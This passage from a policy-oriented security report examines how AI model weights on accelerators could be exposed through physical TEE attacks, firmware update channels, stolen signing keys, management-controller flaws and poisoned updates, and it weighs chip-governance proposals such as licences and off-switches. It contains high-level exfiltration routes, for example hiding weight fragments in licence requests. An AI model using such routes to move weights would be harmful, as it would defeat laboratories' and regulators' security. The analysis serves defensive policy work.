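Nvidia said it was aware of the research and promised more details once the researchers had published. It told Goodin that physical controls, in addition to trust controls such as those in Intel TDX, "reduce the risk to GPUs for this style of attack". Physical controls do help, because the attack requires physical access to the server. But TDX was one of the protections that failed, so in practice Nvidia's answer depends on physical security.

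### Outside studies of Nvidia's system

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, first published in 2025, is the most thorough independent study of Nvidia's confidential computing. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, tested an H100 on a server with AMD's SEV-SNP. They found no way to read weights, but they could not examine the path that weights take. They reported all their findings to Nvidia.

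Gu and colleagues first tested the firewall that keeps the host out of the GPU. They read every address in a 16-megabyte region through which the host normally controls the chip. With protection off, roughly 333,000 of about 4.2 million reads (7.94%) returned data. With protection on, only 1,042 did, and almost all the rest returned zero. Nvidia hasn't published what most of those addresses do, and Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain why the ones still readable must stay that way.

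They also identified six kinds of traffic between the protected virtual machine and the GPU. Nvidia encrypted the contents of the commands they examined but left some of the surrounding information readable by the host. An attacker on the host could follow the GPU's activity, estimate the size of large transfers from their timing and possibly interfere with the order of commands. The signals that report when GPU memory has been wiped had no protection. Like the telemetry discussed earlier, these leaks reveal something about the workload but not the model's weights.

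Model weights normally reach the GPU through CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips. Much of CUDA is closed, so Gu and colleagues could only reason about how it ought to protect weights, and they marked its security as unknown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes weights as protected everywhere from the processor to the links between GPUs, but this description is background to its speed measurements. Nothing suggests that the encryption of weights is faulty, but outsiders have less evidence about it than about the encryption of less important traffic.

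Gu and colleagues were limited to a single GPU and could not test the newer direct connection that encrypts traffic in hardware. They also couldn't look inside the GPU's firmware, and it remained unclear which of two security processors performed the attestation, since Nvidia's patents pointed to one and a talk by its engineers to the other. *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, from the security firm CENSUS, evaluated H100 GPUs with Intel TDX on Google Cloud, concentrating on the attestation process and tools available to a customer.

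Systems that protect eight of Nvidia's older Hopper GPUs together do not encrypt the traffic between them. A reply on Nvidia's developer forum, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirmed that a physical attack could expose this traffic, but added that few people outside Nvidia would have equipment able to read its proprietary connection. The scarcity of that equipment offers some protection against a thief with a small budget, but not much against a state. Blackwell encrypts these links, so a laboratory that rents servers in a country it distrusts has a good reason to avoid Hopper.

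The firewall keeps the host from accessing the unencrypted weights inside the GPU. The weights are also hard to reach physically because the memory sits in the same package as the processor. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe it is difficult and would probably destroy the chip. They place such attacks outside the threat model, the list of attacks the system should stop. None of the eleven attacks in the table read a GPU's memory.

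### Why chipmakers exclude physical attacks

Early SGX resisted physical attacks better because its memory encryption also detected tampering and replayed data, but it could protect at most 512 megabytes. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up these guarantees to raise the limit to 1 terabyte for servers. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fully addressing physical attacks would mean significant trade-offs in the total cost of ownership. The cheaper encryption has obvious appeal for customers running AI models, whose servers hold terabytes of memory and whose main concern is speed.

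The exclusion also reflects the fact that chipmakers designed server TEEs mainly for companies that rent machines in large data centers and worry about a rogue administrator or a hacked operating system. The data center's guards are expected to deal with intruders. In its reply to TEE.fail, AMD pointed to the many other layers of security in a modern data center. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

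AMD says SEV-SNP can help against someone who removes memory from a server and reads it later, but not against someone who tampers with the memory while the virtual machine runs. Its threat model also excludes some attacks that need no physical contact. AMD's *TDXRay*, a response to a study of Intel TDX, says the side channels involved were already known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model, and advises software developers to write code that doesn't leak through them.

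Customers often don't know about the exclusions. Goodin found misleading or unclear assurances from more than a dozen organisations. Nvidia said its TEE protected against "anyone with physical access to the servers". Anthropic, in a post about confidential chats, said the enclave "includes protections against physical attacks", though its own plans for protecting weights relied on cloud providers for physical security. HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, told Goodin that excluding physical access was surprising "when it's the entire point". Moore's claim is too strong for a bank that rents servers from Google, but about right for a regulator trying to control a chip in a smuggler's warehouse.

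### A guarded data center and a hostile owner

*Physical integrity* reports that an intruder at a Google data center would have to get past armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. An attack on the hardware there would need several people who knew what was happening, any of whom might leave traces or talk. If the weights are in such a building and the operator is honest, TEE.fail adds little to a thief's options. The remaining risk comes mainly from insiders and from software flaws like Fabricked, which an operator can exploit without physical access to a machine.

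A hostile owner has none of these problems and also controls the operating system, the other condition for TEE.fail. Export enforcement assumes this kind of owner, so a usage meter that relies on a processor's TEE would face the attacks that Intel and AMD say they don't protect against. A laboratory would face the same attacks if its weights ran in a foreign data center under a government it doesn't trust.

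Good physical security at the laboratory's own site may not be enough. *TEE Anchor* considers an attacker who has their own TEE machine and tries to convince a customer that it belongs to a trusted organisation, without ever entering that organisation's data center. If the customer accepts any genuine processor, security depends on the least protected machine that could answer the request.

Governments can sometimes gain access without a break-in. *Physical integrity* argues that a government could get what it wanted through a cloud provider's lawyers, and cites national security letters, which are US demands for records that come with a gag order. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. These letters cover records, so forcing a company to tamper with a server would probably require other powers. Governments with fewer legal limits could order the tampering, and a cloud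 company in such a country might be unable to refuse or to warn the laboratory.

The same analysis suggests that Intel and AMD may keep copies of the root secrets in their chips, which a government could demand, though it describes this as speculative. Nertney says that Nvidia destroys all copies of each GPU's private identity key during manufacture. If Nvidia does this properly, nobody can force it to hand over those keys later. A government could still order Nvidia to certify a key for a fake device, because Nvidia controls the certificates.

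Ansari argues that hardware used for governance should aim to reveal tampering rather than to prevent it absolutely, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors use seals on nuclear material. A regulator who finds a broken seal can still impose a penalty or cut off supplies, so a chip that only reveals tampering can be good enough for export enforcement. The same chip can be inadequate for protecting weights, because a laboratory may find the broken seal only after its weights have been stolen, and it can't get them back.

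### Proving which building a chip is in

Daniel Genkin, who worked on Foreshadow, SGAxe, WireTap and TEE.fail, told Goodin that users can't tell whether a server is in a reputable facility "or an attacker's basement". His team recommends adding location checks to attestation, or accepting only processors on a list of those known to be in secure buildings. Location verification would then protect data directly, as well as enforcing export rules. If a laboratory released keys only to machines in a particular data center, a forged report from elsewhere would not be enough to obtain them.

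The timed checks described earlier are too coarse to distinguish a Google data center from a nearby warehouse, so someone has to connect a particular processor with a particular building by other means.

Several groups are working on that connection. After the TEE.fail researchers attacked its blockchain network, Secret Labs joined other companies in Proof of Cloud, a consortium whose members check one another's servers and confirm that they are in guarded data centers. Intel has published Platform Ownership Endorsement, a format in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a specific processor. *Physical integrity* calls this the most important near-term development, but says Intel had not yet shipped the tools for it. The paper also notes that Google's attestation for virtual machines running on TDX and SEV-SNP doesn't include a signed statement that the machine is in a Google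 building, while Microsoft's includes the equivalent.

*TEE Anchor* similarly has the organisation that owns the machines vouch for them. All these schemes move trust from the chip back to the operator, although the TEE was meant to remove the need to trust the operator. This is reasonable for a laboratory, which can choose a cloud company it trusts and require that company's signature before releasing weights. A regulator tracking a smuggled chip can't choose a trusted operator, because the smuggler is the only one available to vouch for the machine.

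## Firmware update channels

Most fixes for the software attacks on TEEs reached customers as firmware or microcode updates, and governance features for chips already in use would probably arrive the same way. Controlling this update channel would help a thief more than exploiting most flaws in the features delivered through it.

### How an update reaches an accelerator

Nvidia writes the firmware for its accelerators and signs each release. Operators of its eight-GPU DGX H100 and H200 servers download the packages from a support website, according to Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates*. Operators can install the packages from the operating system or through the management controller. The second route requires the controller's network address, a user name and a password. On servers that pair Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia CPUs, the management controller is the only route that Nvidia lists for installing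 the full bundle, including the GPU firmware.

A firmware update interrupts all the server's work. Under Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps*, operators first stop all GPU activity, because even a command that reads the GPU's status can block the update. They then update the management controller, the motherboard, the GPU board, the network cards, a security chip and the drives. The server restarts several times, and at one stage someone must cut the power for five to six minutes. Boards with very old GPU firmware need an intermediate version first. Nvidia warns that a heavy load during the update can leave a component unusable. A laboratory with thousands of servers therefore has good reason to update in batches and to wait until other customers have tried the new firmware.

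The accelerator checks new firmware when it next starts. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how this works on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. At power-on, a small security processor inside the GPU starts running code that nobody can change after manufacture. The driver on the host gives it the location and signature of the next piece of firmware. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that piece, which then checks and starts the GPU's main firmware. In the older Ampere generation, the driver had to guide several processors through more stages. Because the host does less in the newer design, a hacked host probably has fewer chances to interfere.

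The same security processor can change some settings, including confidential computing mode, without new firmware. A laboratory that checks only the firmware version could therefore miss an equally important change, which is one reason attestation reports also cover settings.

A signature alone would not stop someone from loading an old, genuine release with a known flaw. The chip therefore uses rollback protection: it stores a minimum version number that can only go up, and starts a release only if the signature is valid and the version is at least that number. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, Nvidia does not support downgrading to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier on servers that use its confidential computing with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later. New drivers can also require newer firmware. The Linux driver in Nvidia's *Version 580.126.16(Linux)* will not start on some Hopper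 GPUs that have older firmware.

In practice, a firmware update can require turning off another protection. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support note about an H100 server, describes a failed update to the root-of-trust chip that accompanies the GPU. The installer failed because the server's Secure Boot setting restricted direct access to the hardware, and Dell's remedy was to disable Secure Boot. A careful operator would turn it back on afterwards, but the server would be less protected until then.

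In this arrangement, Nvidia controls which firmware can run, but the operator chooses whether and when to install it. A lab can test a release on a spare server and wait before installing it on the machines that hold its best models, but it usually can't read Nvidia's closed code.

### Licences enforced in firmware

Regulators like this channel because it reaches chips that companies have already bought, while a new hardware feature would take years to spread. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that firmware is harder to tamper with than ordinary software, because it can run on the accelerator itself and the chip accepts only releases that the manufacturer has signed. For the same reasons, a regulator would need substantial help from the chip's designer to write governance firmware.

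The most detailed plan, in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), would make an accelerator stop working unless it has a current licence from a regulator. Each licence is a small file that identifies one chip, includes a serial number and allows a fixed number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs it with a secret key.

When the chip starts, its firmware looks for an unused licence. It checks that the regulator's signature is valid, that the licence is for this chip, and that the serial number is higher than any it has accepted before. It then records the serial number and adds the licence's cycles to an allowance, which falls as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops computing until it finds another licence.

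Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in just under seven days. The chip has to record used licences in memory that the owner can't rewrite. Petrie suggests spare fuses, which the chip can blow only once, but an accelerator may have only tens or hundreds of them. A chip working continuously for five years would need about 270 of the example licences, so with 100 spare fuses each licence would have to last about 18 days. Longer licences would make it harder for a regulator to stop a chip quickly.

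Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. The design is probably simpler than Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining because the chip doesn't need to detect what kind of workload it is running. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists signature checks, rollback protection and key revocation. Petrie infers from this that the chip already has the main security features the design needs, though it may not have enough spare secure memory. No manufacturer has announced a product based on the design.

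The licence check poses fairly little risk to weights because it counts cycles and needs no data from the model. It also works without a network connection, which is an advantage over timed location checks. Staff at an isolated site could email a list of chips to the regulator and carry the licences in by hand. The main weakness is that the chip has to read a file from outside, and programmers often make mistakes in code that does this. Petrie wants independent researchers to attack the design before release and suggests paying people who report flaws.

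The plan depends on two secret keys. Someone who stole the regulator's key could issue unlimited licences, which would defeat the export rule but reveal nothing about any model. Petrie suggests making several regulators sign each licence to reduce that risk. Someone who stole the manufacturer's key, or an insider at the manufacturer, could produce hostile firmware that looked genuine. Petrie discusses this as a way to escape licensing, but for a laboratory it is a far more serious threat, because the firmware would run beside the decrypted weights. The manufacturer needs that key even without on-chip governance, but licensing would give smugglers a new reason to steal it.

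### Who decides when an update runs

For chips already sold, Petrie proposes a law that compels owners to install the licensing firmware, if governments can pass one. Otherwise, owners might have to update to keep their warranty or their favourable treatment when they apply to buy more chips. They would prove compliance through attestation. Requiring owners to update by a deadline is much less intrusive than having the vendor update machines remotely, as the table shows.

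| Arrangement | Who starts the update | Cost of refusing | What it means for weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, as now | The operator | Known flaws stay open, and some new drivers won't run | The laboratory can test a release for as long as it likes |
| Required by a deadline | The operator | Loss of licences, future purchases or warranty | The laboratory can still test, but can't decline |
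| Sent remotely | The vendor or regulator | The operator has to cut the connection | An intruder in the vendor's systems could reach running machines directly |

Petrie's plan requires only a deadline. A laboratory that wants its accelerators to run only tested code, as Thiergart and colleagues recommend, could accept a deadline of several weeks but not remote updates.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) accepts that a sophisticated physical attack might defeat an off-switch that checks licences in firmware, because the attacker would need to break only one check. The paper instead proposes a hardware version, with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Nobody can reliably send a stop signal to a smuggled chip that has no internet connection, so each block stops unless it has recently received a licence. Licences do not carry over when the chip loses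 power, so every restart needs new ones.

An attacker who destroyed all copies of the licensing keys could permanently disable every chip that relied on them. Petrie recommends keeping backups of the keys in several places, and issuing licences that last for days so that a network failure doesn't stop work. The paper also says nobody should be able to use the blocks to take data out of the chip or prevent legitimate use.

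In Petrie's main design, each block requests a licence by sending out a fresh 128-bit (16-byte) random number. Petrie's estimate assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences a day per block, so each chip would send out 32 kilobytes a day and a site with 10,000 chips would send out 320 megabytes. Random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so a device guarding the network could not tell whether an intruder had replaced them with encrypted pieces of a model. In the worst case, a terabyte of weights compressed 16-fold would take 195 days to leave this way, or about 20 days with 10,000 blocks per chip. Petrie's alternative design would be much better for weight security because it builds each request from a block's identity and a counter, so the laboratory could predict and check every request.

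The political objection may be harder to overcome. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to depend on chips that a single authority could disable, and finds no detailed design for sharing that power among countries. Ansari also describes a milder scheme from RAND in which an unlicensed GPU would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Under either scheme, a hostile state that captured the licensing system could interrupt a rival's AI services but would still need another way to get the weights, because disabling or slowing a chip does not copy the model on it.

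### Stolen signing keys

Few recorded signing failures involve accelerators, so most of the evidence is indirect. In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and published employees' login details and company files, including two expired certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows drivers. Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and within days security researchers found malware carrying Nvidia's signature. Nvidia reset employees' passwords and said it had strengthened its network, and Windows administrators could block the certificates.

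The signing certificates that Lapsus$ leaked from Nvidia could help an attacker who already had administrator rights on a Windows computer gain deeper control of it. The leak did not give thieves a route to weights on accelerators, because most AI servers run Linux and nobody has reported that Lapsus$ published a key for signing GPU firmware. It does show that people with far fewer resources than a state could get signing material out of Nvidia.

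A ransomware group stole signing keys from the computer maker MSI in 2023. In the leaked files, the firmware security company Binarly found firmware-signing keys for 57 MSI products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116 products. Boot Guard checks the first firmware a computer runs, before the operating system starts. Someone with the keys who could write to an affected machine's firmware could install a version that passed this check. MSI advised customers to download firmware only from its official website, and Intel said the computer manufacturer had generated the keys.

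MSI could not replace the stolen keys on computers it had already sold, because manufacturers permanently fix a fingerprint of the Boot Guard key in the hardware. The attacker could have taken over only the affected MSI computers, which are mostly not the kind that hold frontier models. If someone stole a server's key, hostile firmware could read any weights that passed unencrypted through the host's memory. The key revocation listed for the H100 would partly address such a theft, but only if Nvidia has spare keys on the chip and notices the theft.

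Careless handling of keys can do as much harm as a break-in. In July 2024 Binarly disclosed PKfail, a problem with platform keys, which control what software a computer will trust at start-up. The firmware supplier AMI had provided a test key labelled "DO NOT TRUST", expecting manufacturers to replace it. Several shipped it in products, and someone later posted the secret half in a public code repository. PKfail affected more than 200 models from makers including Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro. Manufacturers could replace the key with a firmware update because it is stored in rewritable memory. An attacker with administrator or physical access could use the leaked key to gain lasting control of the computer. The keys gave no access to an accelerator's own firmware, so any danger to weights would again come from the host.

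### Signature checks that didn't work

Keeping the signing key secure does not protect a chip that checks signatures incorrectly. Google's security researchers reported such a flaw in AMD processors, CVE-2024-56161, in September 2024. It let an administrator of the host server load microcode that AMD had never signed. The researchers demonstrated it with a harmless change that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. AMD sent a fix to its customers in December and disclosed the flaw publicly in February 2025.

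This flaw could have exposed model weights. AMD acknowledged that it could defeat SEV-SNP, the protection a laboratory would rely on if it sent weights to a rented AMD server. The researchers didn't try to steal a model, and the flaw didn't affect the GPU's own memory. AMD's fix was itself a microcode update, along with new firmware that lets a customer confirm through attestation that the server is patched.

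Nvidia security researchers found a flaw in how management controllers from Supermicro, a large maker of AI servers, check firmware signatures. The flaw let someone with administrator access to the controller install altered firmware. Supermicro released a fix in January 2025, but that September Binarly reported that attackers could bypass it, and described another flaw that defeated the controller's root of trust. Supermicro issued new firmware and said it knew of no attacks that used the flaws.

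An intruder who replaced the controller's firmware could keep control of the server even after its owner reinstalled the operating system. That could expose weights that the host handles unencrypted. The intruder would not gain direct access to the accelerator's memory, and confidential computing mode would add another barrier. The failed repair also matters to regulators, who can use a version number to check that an owner has installed a fix, but not that the fix works.

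*FAARM* (2025) examines Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones and load highly privileged firmware from the ordinary operating system without checking a signature. The MOLE attack used this gap to take data out of memory that a TEE was supposed to protect. *FAARM* proposes adding signature checks, rollback protection and a defence against swapping the firmware file between the check and its use. Nvidia's data-center GPUs already check signatures, so MOLE doesn't apply to them, but it is still the clearest published example of hostile GPU firmware reading protected data.

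### Exposed management controllers

An attacker who controls a management controller may not need to forge an update. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 in AMI's MegaRAC, software that many server makers use for their controllers. The flaw let an attacker who could reach the controller over a network take control of it without a password. AMI had released a fix a week earlier, but each server maker had to build it into its own firmware, and owners then had to install it.

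In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, the first in a management controller to be listed. CISA did not name any victims. A successful attacker could restart the server, install software on it or damage it beyond use. Affected servers included HPE's Cray XD670, an AI server with eight Nvidia GPUs. An attacker could therefore have reached weights on such a server if the weights passed unencrypted through the host, although no public report describes a stolen model.

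Researchers are still finding serious problems of this kind. In August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others (TechRadar, *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*). Scans found 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet. runZero's September follow-up, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), disclosed a critical flaw that let attackers bypass the login on some versions of OpenBMC, the open-source alternative to products like MegaRAC.

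A competent laboratory should not connect its server controllers to the internet. But on Nvidia's newest servers, GPU firmware updates also go through the controller, so a rule requiring frequent updates would make operators use it more often. A rule requiring remote updates would need a path to the controller from outside. Governance rules can avoid that extra exposure by leaving delivery to the operator. The accelerator would still check the signature on any firmware, so an attacker who controlled the path would also need a signing key or a flaw in the check.

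### ASUS and the poisoned update

Attackers can also get the vendor to sign and send their code. In January 2019 the security company Kaspersky discovered that somebody had tampered with ASUS Live Update, the program that delivers firmware and drivers to ASUS computers. ASUS's own servers had distributed the tampered version, with a genuine ASUS signature, between June and November 2018. About 57,000 Kaspersky customers had installed it, and Kaspersky estimated that the total might exceed a million.

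The attackers' code looked for about 600 specific network addresses and did nothing visible on other machines. On the chosen computers, it was built to download another program, which could have given the attackers access to any files there. These were personal computers, and nobody reported that the attackers had targeted AI models. Kaspersky suspected a Chinese-speaking group called Barium. ASUS released a clean version of the software with stronger checks in March 2019 and said the attack had affected only a small number of devices.

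A similar attack on accelerator firmware would be the worst case for weight security. The signature check would pass, and attestation would report approved firmware if the vendor had also published reference values for the altered release. The attack would work without any governance feature, but a rule requiring every owner to update quickly would spread the malicious code to more machines sooner. A registry of chips could also give the attackers the equivalent of those 600 addresses.

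Waiting a few weeks before installing an update would not have helped ASUS customers, because the tampered program went unnoticed for months. Comparing files with other customers would not have helped either, since they all received the same ones. Detecting the tampering required examining the code, which laboratories can't easily do with Nvidia's closed firmware.

### Nvidia's own bulletins

Nvidia's recent record includes flaws in the relevant parts of the machine but no confirmed theft through firmware. The table lists six of these flaws, with records from the UAE Cyber Security Council, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025), GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025), Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260507109* (2026) and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026). The HGX controller is a second management controller on the board that carries the GPUs. A dash means that the record doesn't specify the access condition.

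| Flaw | Where | Access needed | Severity | Could it have exposed weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0114 | HGX controller, Hopper | Administrator of the server's management controller | 8.1 | Possibly: the listed effects include running code and disclosing data |
| CVE-2024-0141 | GPU firmware, Hopper | A customer using the GPU | 6.8 | No: it could only interrupt service |
| CVE-2025-23301 | GPU firmware, HGX and DGX | — | 4.2 | No: it could only interrupt service |
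| CVE-2025-23337 | HGX controller, GB200, GB300 and B300 | Administrator of the server's management controller | — | Possibly: the listed effects include disclosing data |
| CVE-2025-33242 | Microcontroller, B300 | Remote | Low | Probably not: it could interrupt service or alter data |
| CVE-2026-47626 | System firmware, DGX Spark | Privileged user | 8.2 | Yes for models on that machine, a desktop computer |

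The records support at most a possible route to stealing weights through the HGX controller. They list data disclosure among the possible effects of its flaws but don't specify which data, and none mentions GPU memory. To exploit either controller flaw, an attacker first needed administrator access to another part of the server. Hopper servers received a fix in firmware version 1.6.0. The two flaws in GPU firmware could let an attacker stop the chip but not read from it, which is somewhat reassuring, although two flaws are a very small sample.

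Nvidia's networking products have had similar problems. In 2025, heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* described several flaws in Nvidia's AI and network hardware, most of which could give attackers higher privileges. The most dangerous was in BlueField, a network card with its own processors. Nvidia had patches ready, and heise knew of no attacks.

### AI and the number of known flaws

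AI systems now find software flaws much faster than people did a few years ago. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has grown with the total.

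Nvidia's bulletins have grown as well. Its May 2026 driver bulletin covered 14 flaws, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The 30 September bulletin covered 114, according to *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) from the Japanese news site Security NEXT. Of these, 98 were in the GPU display driver, including some in its firmware, and Nvidia rated 63 of the 98 as High. Some could let an attacker run code or read data. Security NEXT does not explain the number. AI is a likely cause, but Nvidia may also have saved up fixes for one large release.

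Fixes are not keeping up with the software flaws that AI finds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, from November 2026, describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix. Some of the reports were recent, and the ledger may be missing some fixes, but the gap is far too large for record-keeping alone to explain.

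A firmware backlog is hard to clear because updating a GPU server means stopping its work and cutting the power. Since October 2026, Nvidia has also published its bulletins on GitHub in machine-readable formats, which should help operators find the fixes they need sooner. But attackers can read the bulletins too, and every published fix gives them a clue to the flaw in the old version. A laboratory that leaves a server unpatched for three months now takes a greater risk than it would have in 2024.

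### More code against faster repairs

These figures support both sides of the argument about governance features. Any added code can contain flaws, and AI will help attackers find them. But Nvidia also repairs existing flaws through updates, and a rule requiring owners to keep their firmware current would fix many of those flaws sooner. A simple model shows when the benefit of faster repairs outweighs the risk of new flaws.

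Suppose people find λ serious firmware flaws a year at a steady average rate, and an operator takes an average of w years to install each fix. If the flaws turn up independently of one another, the share of time during which at least one known flaw is open on the machine is

P = 1 − e^(−λw)

The table uses invented numbers. It assumes four flaws a year in the existing firmware and half a flaw a year in the governance code.

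| Operator | Flaws per year | Average time to install a fix | Time with a known flaw open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow operator, no governance feature | 4 | 3 months | 63% |
| Slow operator, feature with compulsory updates | 4.5 | 2 months | 53% |
| Fast laboratory, no governance feature | 4 | 1 month | 28% |
| Fast laboratory, feature with compulsory updates | 4.5 | 1 month | 31% |

Compulsory updates improve security for operators that are slow to update, even though they add code. A laboratory that already updates quickly gains nothing from the deadline, and the extra code leaves it slightly less secure. The laboratories with the most valuable weights are probably among the fastest to update, so the rule would slightly weaken their security and mainly help others. They would still benefit if they rented servers from a slow operator.

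The model treats all flaws alike, which makes the governance feature look safer than it is if its code runs inside the accelerator and most other flaws are harder to exploit. It also leaves out poisoned updates, which are rare but could expose every machine at once. A regulator could get most of the benefit without adding any code by requiring owners to install security fixes by a deadline and prove they have done so with the attestation reports that Nvidia's accelerators already produce.

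## What happened when other systems were built for outside access

A rule that makes owners install fixes by a deadline leaves them in charge of their machines, but some proposals would let a vendor or a government act on a chip directly. NVIDIA's August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, calls backdoors and kill switches in chips "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Engineers have been building outside access into other systems for decades, and five well-known cases can help test that claim. They are not a fair sample, because people write about the systems that failed and rarely about those that nobody abused.

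### Nvidia's argument and China's complaint

The post responded to policymakers who wanted built-in controls that could disable a GPU remotely without its user's knowledge or consent. Nvidia compares such a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It argues that the switch would create a single point of failure, whereas good security uses several layers so that no one flaw can bring a system down. It cites the quick response by governments and companies to Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, and says that the law rightly requires companies to fix weaknesses, not create them. It also expects kill switches to make foreign customers lose trust in American technology.

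Nvidia makes an exception for optional software that the user controls, such as the function that finds or wipes a lost phone. It relied on the same distinction when it first described the service that became Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds outside the United States will now have to run that service, so it will no longer be optional for them.

The post doesn't mention timed location checks, but it appeared during a dispute about tracking and shutdown. A few days earlier, on 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China had summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor safety risks" of the H20, a less powerful accelerator that Nvidia made for the Chinese market under US export rules. The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration let H20 sales resume, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Nvidia replied that its chips had no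 backdoors.

TRT World (2025) quoted the regulator as citing US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and a supposed revelation by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology to track, locate and remotely shut down its chips. This is weak evidence about the H20, because the regulator did not claim to have found anything in one. The regulator may also have had commercial motives, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But an American laboratory would have the same worry about a governance feature, that somebody else might control the machine that holds its models. The regulator treated tracking and shutdown as one problem, although they would harm an owner in very different ways.

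### The Clipper chip

Clipper is the historical example in Nvidia's post. The US government announced it in April 1993 as an encryption chip that would protect phone calls from everyone except police with permission to listen. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed the cipher. At the start of each call, the chip sent an encrypted copy of that call's key. Each chip also had its own unique key, and two agencies would each hold half of it. Police could combine the halves to recover the call's key.

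In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) writes that AT&T had planned to sell a telephone scrambler with ordinary encryption. At the government's urging, AT&T switched to Clipper and recalled the earlier model. In return, the government agreed to buy a significant number of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested a later device from the same family as the Clipper chip. The NSA had provided samples and agreed that he could publish the results. He found that a user could keep the strong encryption while sending a copy of the key that was useless to the government. The attack needed only the device's ordinary interface, because the chip's check on the copy was too weak. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that Clipper had met the government's "basic design objective" of secure communication that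 still allowed lawful wiretaps, but Blaze's finding meant this was true only for users who didn't try to get round the wiretap access.

Nvidia's post says that Clipper's flaws could have let malicious parties tamper with the system, which describes Blaze's result loosely. His method let users evade government eavesdropping, but it didn't let strangers listen to anyone's calls. The danger to users came from the stored keys, which Blaze calls a very attractive target for eavesdroppers. Nobody is known to have stolen those keys, but few people used Clipper, and the government gave up on the idea by the end of the 1990s. Clipper is therefore good evidence that users will defeat a control they dislike, as miners did with Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate limiter, but it is only a warning about theft.

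The equivalent of Clipper on an accelerator would be a regulator holding keys that could decrypt a laboratory's weights. Location verification, metering, telemetry and attestation don't require such keys. A closer parallel is AT&T's decision to replace a product that had no outside key with one that did. A metering rule that made laboratories turn off confidential computing would similarly weaken protection, even if nobody attacked the meter.

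Clipper may also have been less necessary than the government believed. The latest official wiretap report when Blaze was writing covered 3,194 cases. Police encountered encryption in six of them and lost no evidence because of it. They could often get the information from a computer at one end of the conversation. The figures would probably be different now that encrypted messaging apps are common. Regulators of AI chips should still ask whether they could get the information they need from audits or electricity meters before adding an access route to the chip.

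### Wiretapping systems in Greece and the United States

Clipper failed before many people depended on it, but phone companies have run wiretapping systems for decades. Ericsson's telephone switches in Greece had a function for copying calls to the police with a court's approval. Prevelakis and Spinellis report in *The Athens Affair* that somebody used it to tap about 100 mobile phones on the Vodafone network in 2004 and 2005. The targets included the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, activists and an employee of the US embassy. The tappers could listen to the calls, although nobody has found recordings.

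Vodafone had not bought Ericsson's wiretapping product, but a software update in early 2003 installed its call-copying function without the management program that phone companies use to enter court orders. Vodafone therefore had no list of approved taps to compare with the active ones, a check that could have revealed an intruder. The intruders secretly added software to the switches in August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics. They needed deep access to the switches and rare knowledge of Ericsson's system, but investigators never established whether they had inside help.

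The taps ran for about seven months, until an update to the hidden software interfered with text messages and Ericsson looked for the cause. Vodafone removed the software almost immediately, which probably warned the intruders. It later lost access logs in an upgrade and destroyed visitor records under its routine policy. A Greek regulator fined the company €76 million.

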